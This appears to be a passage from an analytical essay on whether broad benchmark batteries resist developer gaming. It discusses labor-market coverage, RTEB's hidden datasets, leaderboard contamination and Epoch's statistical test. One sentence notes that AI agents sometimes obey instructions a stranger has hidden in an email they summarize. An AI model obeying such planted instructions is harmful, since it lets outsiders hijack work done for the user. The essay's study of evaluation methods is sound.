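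An evaluator could respond by changing the score over time. In the example with nine measured abilities and a floor of 1, a unit spent on the unmeasured tenth would add about 11 times as much value as a unit spent on any other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the score always counts the attributes where a unit of budget adds the most and the least value, and the optimizer leaves the others untouched, the process reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires the evaluator to be able to measure every attribute and to know how much each one matters. An evaluator who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Rotating the components of a battery stops developers from neglecting the same tested abilities for years, but it does nothing for an ability that has no test.

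### What current benchmarks leave out

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labor market. GPT-5 matched a sample of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to categories in O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. People also checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

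Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work, 70% of legal work and 71% of architecture and engineering work is digital, so AI agents could in principle attempt it. Yet these fields account for 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the benchmark examples, respectively. The skills tested are mostly getting information and working with computers. Benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

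A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee broad coverage. For each benchmark, the table shows the share of O\*NET's fields of work and the share of its work skills that at least one task touches.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fields of work | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (business software) | 16,833 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
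| TheAgentCompany (a simulated company) | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

GDPval's 220 tasks cover almost as many fields as all 43 benchmarks combined. Experts wrote them to represent 44 occupations, while WebShop's 12,251 tasks are variations on buying something from a website.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Benchmark designers favor tasks they can describe in a sentence or two and check automatically. A test suite can check whether a program works within seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether a manager was right to cancel a project, and even then people may disagree. Hiring experts to write tasks helps, but *ORQA* (2026), which proposes a set of questions based on real occupations, points out that doing this repeatedly for hundreds of occupations is expensive. Adding whatever tasks are easiest to build mostly gives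 a battery more of what it already has, which is one reason the effective breadth of large batteries is so low.

The emphasis on programming may do less harm than these numbers suggest. People use software in nearly every field, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so better coding could improve other kinds of work. Employment is also only one measure of what matters, and it leaves out unpaid work and most of what people ask AI models at home. But the OLMES audit, which used workers' own wishes instead of employment, also found a poor match.

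Coverage figures can overstate what benchmarks measure, because one loosely related task is enough to cover a category. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 O\*NET work activities. The benchmarks cover 24 of them, and the other 17 are physical and managerial. Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks and found that 85.4% had some coverage, so the figure depends a good deal on the method.

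Even the 24 are doubtful. The activity "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks. Nine are versions of MMLU, such as MMLU-Pro and two French editions, and five are versions of MMMU, an exam with images. Only two, HealthBench and its harder version, are clearly about health care. The two benchmarks for "Developing Objectives and Strategies" are a version of GDPval and the bar exam. The battery mostly contains multiple-choice exams, but an evaluator who counted these entries would think it covered nursing and strategy.

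A single task can also have gaps. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) compares what a piece of work requires with what the benchmark's scoring checks. It distinguishes a scope boundary, where a requirement falls outside what the benchmark is meant to test, from an evaluation gap, where the benchmark is meant to test the requirement but its scoring doesn't check it. For example, if a task asks for a financial report but the scoring checks only the totals, a developer can neglect the report's explanation without losing points.

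### A simulated market with lopsided benchmarks

Nobody can observe how developers would have spent their money if the benchmarks had been different. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores such questions with a simulation in which six fictional AI companies compete for 40 months. Each month, the companies divide their budgets, an evaluator publishes their scores, and users, funders and a regulator respond. In some runs, language models decide for the companies, funders and regulator, and in others, fixed rules do.

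Each company has six abilities, which each benchmark weights differently. Users also have their own weights, which represent their needs. The table compares the average weights across the 13 benchmarks with users' average needs at the start of a run.

| Ability | Weight in the benchmarks | Weight in users' needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Knowledge | 0.16 | 0.18 |
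| Safety | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Communication | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Agentic work | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With these weights, a gain of 0.1 in reasoning adds 0.026 to the average score and 0.018 to users' satisfaction. The same gain in communication adds 0.017 to the score and 0.027 to satisfaction. A company that follows the scores therefore improves reasoning, which gives its users two thirds of the benefit of an equal gain in communication. By the end of a run, organizations make up more of the market and the need for safety has risen to about 0.22, so the average score underweights safety too.

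Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test whether keeping benchmarks private narrows the gap between a model's score and how well it serves the users whose needs best match the benchmark. When they made all 13 private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three in the runs with language models. One of the three was a clinical reasoning benchmark that mostly measures knowledge. The simulation assumes that a private version weights abilities slightly differently from the public one, and here it gave more weight to reasoning. The companies were already strong in reasoning, because the other benchmarks rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose with no benefit to users. In the rule-based runs, the clinical gap no longer widened when the starting set included a benchmark of specialist knowledge. In this model, keeping benchmarks private doesn't correct a bad choice of components and can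 sometimes mask its effects.

The simulation assumes the mismatch in the table. Dave and colleagues chose the six abilities and the benchmarks' weights, and modeled the set of benchmarks on those available in 2023. They judged users' needs from surveys of how each profession uses AI, and defined satisfaction as the company's abilities weighted by those needs. They also fixed the share of research priorities that comes from benchmarks at 80%. When they considered only the users who care most about safety, the result changed direction on four of the 13 benchmarks. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and make no predictions about real markets. Its assumption that benchmarks overweight coding does agree with Wang and colleagues' counts.

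### Choosing components from a theory

Evaluators can decide what a battery should measure and then find or write tests for it, instead of collecting available tests. HELM's map of scenarios was a step in this direction, and the ADeLe Team's list of 18 abilities goes further. An evaluator who starts from such a list can see which abilities have no test.

The best-known theories of abilities, however, describe people. The psychologist John Carroll built his 1993 account of human abilities by reanalyzing more than 460 sets of test scores. His list therefore depends on which tests earlier psychologists had thought of, and like any factor analysis it misses abilities that nearly everyone has. AI models fail at some of these. Hardly any office worker asked to summarize an email would obey instructions that a stranger had hidden in it, so no human test measures the ability to ignore them. AI agents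 sometimes do obey such instructions, and a battery built from a theory of human intelligence would probably miss the problem.

Other designers start from lists of work. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a benchmark of software tasks that selects programs by their estimated contribution to GDP. It covers all 22 major groups in the US government's classification of occupations, and an agent carries out the tasks in the software itself. This gives an evaluator a defined population to sample from, which Baxter's theorem requires and most batteries lack. A developer who prepared for the whole list would have to prepare for a wide range of real work. But the method covers only work that people do with software, and GDP gives little weight to things that matter but don't cost much, such as whether a model tells a worried patient the truth.

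A list of work and a list of abilities miss different things, so an evaluator could use both. The work list would supply realistic tasks, and the ability list would show which abilities those tasks rarely require. Neither list makes management decisions easier to score. An evaluator who finds a category that no component measures has to pay experts to judge the answers, accept a cruder automatic check that developers can target, or report the category as untested.

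## What has happened to broad batteries in use

Developers have competed on broad public batteries since GLUE, but there is less evidence than one would expect on whether breadth prevents gaming. Maintainers have written a good deal about gaming, but few have measured it. Those who did mostly compared public tests with hidden ones, and such comparisons don't show whether a battery of forty tests is harder to game than a battery of four.

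### MTEB

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine can find documents for a query by comparing these lists. In 2022 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). According to MTEB (2025), it broadened existing search benchmarks to cover many other uses of embeddings. The first version had 58 datasets in eight groups, such as search, sorting texts by topic, and judging how similar two sentences are. Its leaderboard ranked models by average score. An expanded version, MMTEB, has more than 500 tasks in 10 categories and over 250 languages, which makes it one of the largest batteries in any field.

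Developers targeted MTEB despite its breadth. *Introducing RTEB* (2025), published by Hugging Face, which hosts the MTEB leaderboard, announces a new battery from the MTEB maintainers. It describes a gap between models' reported scores and their performance on unseen data, and attributes the gap to training data that overlaps with the evaluation datasets. According to the announcement, the overlap is evident in the published training data of several models, whether or not the developers intended it. The maintainers track how many of the evaluation datasets each developer admits to having trained on, and they often recommend a model with a slightly lower score and fewer such datasets. These counts depend on what developers choose to disclose.

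We would expect this outcome from the pipeline example. Developers mostly train embedding models by showing them a query with a text that matches it and several that don't, and teaching them to tell the texts apart. The same method works for law, medicine and computer code, with different examples. stephantul, in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, points out that a developer can also climb the leaderboard without training on any MTEB data, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the public score. stephantul doesn't think this is always bad, because everyone learns from the tricks that teams disclose. The problem is that teams try many changes in private and report only the ones that worked.

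### RTEB's hidden datasets

RTEB, released in October 2025, covers only search. It launched with 20 open datasets and 13 hidden ones, in fields such as law, finance, health care and code. The maintainers run the hidden tests themselves and publish only statistics, a description and a few sample items for each hidden dataset. They reasoned that a model has probably overfitted if it does much worse on the hidden datasets than on the open ones, and reported that some models already showed a notable drop.

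Octen, which makes embedding models, has published average scores on both halves for 18 models. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how near the top of its first ten results a model ranks the relevant documents. These are six of the 18.

| Model | Open datasets | Hidden datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.020 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.743 | 0.828 | 0.084 |
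| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.731 | 0.784 | 0.053 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.086 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 0.653 | 0.794 | 0.141 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.200 |

All 18 models scored higher on the hidden datasets, by 0.104 on average. The hidden datasets are evidently easier, so a model that overfitted the open ones might still score higher on the hidden ones, but its score would rise less than its rivals' scores. Cohere's model and Octen's smaller 4B model both score 0.794 on the hidden datasets, but on the open ones Octen's scores 0.775 and Cohere's scores 0.653. Either Octen's training suits the open datasets especially well, or something about the hidden ones suits Cohere's model.

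Language may explain part of the gap between a model's scores on the open and hidden datasets. According to the descriptions in the launch list, seven of the 13 hidden datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while only four of the 20 open ones test languages other than English. One reader of the announcement noticed that English-only models did worse on the hidden part and multilingual models did better. The gap therefore partly measures a model's ability in French and Japanese. If the maintainers had collected all 33 datasets first and then chosen at random which to hide, the two parts would have differed only by chance, and a gap would have been much easier to interpret.

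stephantul's results raise the same difficulty. Two small multilingual models had practically identical averages on MTEB, 47.23 and 47.24. On RTEB's open datasets they scored 23.2 and 24.5, and on the hidden ones 36.6 and 43.7. The hidden datasets separated two models that a much broader battery had ranked as equals. But the weaker one had learned by copying a larger model, and nothing suggests that its developers had targeted MTEB. The two models may simply differ in how well they search, a difference that the average over all of MTEB's tasks concealed.

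Comparing Octen's model with Qwen3-Embedding-8B in the same table is more informative. Octen built its models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3 models on millions of synthetic query-document pairs designed to cover every domain and language in RTEB, so it was openly targeting the whole battery. If Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a fair stand-in for Octen's starting point, this training raised the open score by 0.064 and the hidden score by 0.032, so about half of the gain carried over. Scores near the top have less room to rise, but the open gain is still larger when measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score (24% against 15%).

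Half is a respectable amount of transfer, and far more than the pipeline example assumed. But the result comes from one company, and the hidden datasets cover the same four fields that Octen had trained for. Datasets from other fields, such as cooking recipes or patent drawings, might have shown no gain.

### Why the "Private" column disappeared

According to a note on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard page, the team has "temporarily removed" the "Private" column, which showed the hidden scores. The note gives no reason but refers readers to an announcement about the decision.

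The column was probably removed because of a dispute over access to the hidden datasets. Octen complained in a public issue on MTEB's GitHub page that some leaderboard participants had access to them. Someone who has read the test questions can choose better training data without training on the questions themselves, and might do so unintentionally. According to Octen, core members of the MTEB team acknowledged that access gave these participants a structural advantage, and the community began to discuss suspending the hidden scores' influence on the ranking and setting up a multi-party oversight committee.

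Octen competes on the leaderboard, so it is not a neutral source. It says it took first place on January 12, 2026, and that ranking depended on the open datasets, because voyage-3-large beat it on the hidden ones. Octen also cites as evidence that some models' main advantages are concentrated in the hidden datasets. That pattern has an innocent explanation, since a model never tuned to the open datasets would show it too. The largest difference in the table is for e5-mistral, which Microsoft researchers released more than a year before RTEB existed.

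The maintainers had foreseen part of the problem. They promised not to publish models trained on the hidden datasets, and to test on those datasets only through public channels. This promise covers training on the items, but the maintainers still have the advantage of knowing what the items look like.

At least three of the private datasets also drew on public material. Hugging Face describes one as a reworking of TAT-QA, a public set of finance questions. Another is a Japanese subset of CoNaLa, a public coding challenge, and a third consists of tax cases from a public archive of French court decisions. A developer who collected ordinary legal and financial text could have trained on much of this material without inside access.

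### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open-weight language models by their average score on public benchmarks. It opened in 2023 with ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. That autumn the maintainers added GSM8K, the pronoun benchmark WinoGrande and the reading test DROP. They withdrew DROP within weeks, after they found that the scoring code marked some correct answers wrong. This left six benchmarks, nearly all with short answers. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face ran the tests for free.

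Some contamination came from shared training data. UltraFeedback, a popular collection of rated answers for fine-tuning chat models, contained questions from TruthfulQA, so developers who used it in good faith ended up with a model trained on part of the test. The contamination then spread through merging, which means averaging the parameters of several existing models to make a new one. Merging needs no training and little computing power, so a hobbyist could merge the current leaders, submit the result, keep it if it scored higher, and repeat the process. Models merged from a contaminated one kept its advantage. By early 2024, merged models with 7 billion parameters ranked above well-known models ten times their size.

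In the later data behind the rigging study's figures for BIG-Bench Hard, 718 uploaders entered 4,507 models, an average of about six attempts each.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the whole battery, citing human-level scores on several components, signs of contamination in some models, and errors in some of the benchmarks. The new battery consisted of MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning over long stories), the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard. These benchmarks were harder, but there were still only six, and they were still public. IFEval later became the heavily targeted test of instruction following that Pyatkin and colleagues examined.

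Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after evaluating about 13,000 models. The maintainers said that models had changed and the benchmarks no longer matched what people wanted from models, so the ranking risked encouraging work that no longer mattered.

Defenders of breadth can fairly object that six short-answer tests were never a broad battery. The history shows that six components are too few when an attempt takes almost no effort, but not whether forty would have been enough, because Hugging Face never tried that many. Its 2024 change made the components harder but kept the number at six, so it didn't test the effect of breadth either.

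### Epoch's test for optimized benchmarks

Ho and colleagues ran the only direct statistical test of gaming in a broad index. They asked whether models look more capable on the benchmarks developers care about than on the rest.

They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight companies had publicly reported a score on it. Of the benchmarks on their list, 26 were optimized-for and 15 were not. The second group is generally newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks from 2024 onward. That left nine optimized-for benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. They compared these with the ten others that had scores from the most models, which covered tasks such as puzzles, games and computer-aided design.

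The researchers fitted the index's formula to each group separately, which gave every model two capability numbers. Two separate fits have no common scale, so they put one benchmark, the anchor, into both groups and fixed its difficulty and slope. They repeated the exercise with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results. (The paper counts 19 benchmarks but averages over 20 anchors, without explaining the difference.)

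On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, or two to three months of progress at the rates the paper estimates. Ho and colleagues then split the benchmarks at random 100 times per anchor to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. The random splits produced a gap as large as the observed one 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the anchor, and 22% of the time on average. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

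This result is weak evidence against gaming. Random splits of nine benchmarks against ten differ a lot, and a rough calculation from the reported probabilities suggests that the gap would have needed to be 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. A three-month advantage could easily go undetected. The observed gap was also in the direction expected from gaming. The 20 anchors add little confidence because every run reuses nearly the same data.

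The classification blurs the comparison further. A company that reports a score once hasn't necessarily trained for it, and the label applies to every company's models, although only one company may have published a score. Comparing the companies that report a benchmark with those that don't would be sharper. Spillover also shrinks the gap, because a developer who trains hard for SWE-bench Verified will probably improve on GSO-Bench, a test of software optimization in the other group. The date filter removed MMLU and GSM8K, the two benchmarks for which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have the best evidence of targeting. Ho and colleagues had deliberately collected few models that were heavily optimized for one benchmark, such as the many specialized coding agents built for SWE-bench Verified. They had good reason to do this for a capability index, but it left some of the likeliest cases of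 gaming out of the test.

The most serious limit is that the formula estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores. Suppose that every student in a country gets ten extra marks on a chemistry exam because the questions leaked. Someone who judges exams by their marks will conclude that the exam was easy, and will not change their opinion of the students. Similarly, if targeting raises every model's performance on a benchmark by the same amount of capability, the fit lowers the benchmark's difficulty by that amount and leaves the models' capability numbers unchanged. If stronger models gain proportionally more, the fitted slope changes to account for the difference. So the test can only detect targeting that helps some models more than others in an irregular way. It would miss most of the effect if all the leading companies targeted the same list about equally hard, which is the case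 that should worry users of the index most.

Another of their checks supports using a broad battery. They dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times and re-estimated the yearly rate of progress each time. The median was 0.54 units, against 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. No small group of benchmarks drives the trend, so a developer who inflated scores on two or three of them would hardly affect it, though inflating scores across the whole battery could.

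### Drawing environments at random

The idea of hiding or varying the components predates language models. In 2011 Shimon Whiteson, Brian Tanner, Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone argued that reinforcement learning was especially vulnerable to what they called environment overfitting. A researcher who evaluates a learning program on one simulated task, such as balancing a pole, can tune the program to that pole's length and weight. The program looks general because it still learns from scratch each time, but the researcher has built part of the answer into its settings.

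Whiteson and colleagues proposed defining a distribution of environments and evaluating the program on several drawn from it. They demonstrated this with a learning method that adapts to the range of values its inputs take. The method helps little on a single known task, because a researcher can look up the range and enter it by hand, but it helps more when the tasks vary. The usual evaluation would have hidden this improvement.

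Drawing a battery's tasks at random removes the fixed list that a dispatcher needs to route each task to a specialized solution, but the defense then depends on the distribution the tasks are drawn from. Procgen did this only in part, varying the levels of each game but not the list of games. Most language-model batteries keep the same items and the same kinds of task from one evaluation to the next.

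### Reweighting and retesting

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes changes to a battery for judging artificial general intelligence, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025. The battery covers ten abilities adapted from a theory of human intelligence and gives each 10% of the score. A model with 90% on processing speed and nothing on long-term memory gets 9 points for its speed. Reynolds thinks this is too generous to a system that can't retain anything it learns.

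Reynolds describes general intelligence as a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them working under strain, and therefore argues that abilities that others depend on should count for more. An illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning and 6% to speed, based on how strongly each ability depends on the general factor in people and on judgments about which abilities support others. The fast model without memory would then get 5.4 points for its speed. Reynolds treats the weights as a starting point and asks evaluators to also publish the equal-weight score, with a range showing how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

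The battery would also test more than once. Suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning problems and 30% on similar ones a day later, after a new session has wiped its context. Reynolds would count this as a failure of reasoning, and proposes separate measures of whether a model's pattern of strengths survives such changes, whether it retains facts that the evaluator has taught it, and whether it corrects its own errors. The first of these is

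$$\text{pCSI} = \frac{1 + \bar{r}}{2}$$

where *r̄* is the average correlation between the model's ten original scores and its scores under delay, missing tools or altered questions.

Reynolds expects these additions to reduce gaming while keeping the battery's breadth, but has published no test results. A 72-hour delay catches a model that depends on a long context or an external database, but not one trained for the benchmark, because its parameters don't change during the delay. The correlation can also miss a drop in scores. If every score halved when the evaluator altered the questions, the correlation would still be a perfect 1, because the pattern of scores would be the same. Teaching the model new facts and testing it on them later is more promising, because the evaluator can invent the facts on the day and nobody can train a model on them beforehand.

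### Revisions of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, the company whose scores Zhu and others analyzed, revises its Intelligence Index by replacing components. The January 2026 version dropped MMLU-Pro, the AIME 2025 math competition and LiveCodeBench. It had ten components in four equally weighted groups covering agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. The new components included professional tasks based on GDPval and a test of factual knowledge that the company wrote and only partly published. More revisions followed during the year.

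The company replaced the old components mainly because they had become too easy, but replacing them also makes it less rewarding to target individual benchmarks. Developers had favored AIME 2025 in their announcements, so a good deal of preparation for it stopped helping their index scores as soon as it was replaced.

Rotating components only delays optimization toward them. The type of task in a new component is public from the day the revision appears, even if some items are not. If developers need three months to prepare for a component and it stays in the index for a year, it is fresh for a quarter of that time. An evaluator who wants half of the components to be fresh at any time has to replace each one every six months, which doubles the cost of building them.

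Artificial Analysis could also have used the revisions to test how much gaming there was. It runs the models itself, so it could compare how far each developer's models moved in the ranking when AIME 2025 left the index. If the models of developers who had advertised AIME scores lost more places than others of similar general strength, that would suggest the developers had targeted the benchmark. Those models might also just be better at math, and telling the difference would require a test with new math problems.

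### What secrecy and rotation cost

When Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks in its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had got worse. Scores from before and after the change could not be compared directly. Evaluators can restore the comparison by rerunning older models, if companies still offer them, or by linking old and new tests statistically, as Epoch does. But linking relies on estimates of each test's difficulty. If every model's score on a test is inflated, the test will appear easier and the inflation will go undetected.

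Hidden tests also need a trustworthy keeper. FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of unpublished math problems, became the subject of a dispute because OpenAI had paid for most of the problems and had access to many of them with their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. OpenAI may have kept its word, but outsiders had to take that on trust, which hidden tests are supposed to make unnecessary.

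An evaluator can't test a model that runs only on its company's servers without sending the company the questions. RTEB's maintainers send every hidden query and document to the companies that offer their models only as a paid service. The companies don't receive the answer key, but they could store the questions, so the hidden component is only sure to be hidden the first time a company's model is tested.

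Errors in hidden datasets are also harder to find. Users could trace the fault in the Open LLM Leaderboard's DROP scores because they could read the questions and the models' answers. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified for the same reason. According to RTEB's description of its hidden German court dataset, the method for labeling relevant documents, based partly on matching words, slightly biases the results, but outsiders cannot check how much. About half of RTEB's datasets started as question-answering tests, which may favor models that match keywords.

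The last problem is that rankings from a small draw of tasks are noisy. Suppose an evaluator draws 10 tasks at random from a pool of 100, and model A beats model B by 3 points on average over the pool, with a standard deviation of 10 points from task to task. The average gap on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so roughly one draw in six will put B ahead. With 40 tasks, this happens less than 1% of the time. On RTEB's 13 hidden datasets, voyage-3-large led Octen's model by 0.012, and changing two or three datasets could reverse that lead. Breadth is therefore most useful with random draws, since a broad draw can be secret and still reliable. A broad draw also uses up the pool faster, as in the model by Truong and colleagues.

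An organization with enough data from its own work can avoid most of these drawbacks by testing models on it privately. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* quotes Tom Aarsen, one of RTEB's creators, who calls such tests "the be-all-end-all" but adds that not everyone has the data. A private test also does little for the public, because nobody else can check it or compare results.

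### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows whether breadth reduces optimization toward a benchmark. MTEB is broad and developers targeted it, but no one knows how much they would have targeted a narrow version. The Open LLM Leaderboard was narrow, and no broad one existed for the same developers at the same time. Epoch's test compares benchmarks within one index, not a broad index with a narrow one. The Octen figures come closest because they measure how much of one developer's gain on a known battery carried over to hidden datasets. But Octen never trained for one dataset alone, so there is nothing to compare its 50% with.

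Nobody seems to have run a study in which the same developers, with the same starting models and budgets, optimize for a narrow battery and for a broad one, and the resulting models are tested on tasks in neither. Such a study would be too expensive with the largest models, and companies would not agree to it. A university group could run a small version. It could give a dozen teams the same open-weight model and a week of computing time, and randomly assign each team to compete for a prize for the highest average score on one, ten or forty benchmarks. The organizers would then score every model on tasks they had chosen in advance and kept secret, including some very different from anything in the batteries.

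The organizers would have to decide how to count effort before announcing the prizes. If teams with forty benchmarks did better on the outside tasks, breadth might have pushed them toward general improvement, or their benchmarks might have included more tasks similar to the outside ones. Sorting the outside tasks by their similarity to the batteries would help separate these explanations, and the least similar tasks would matter most.
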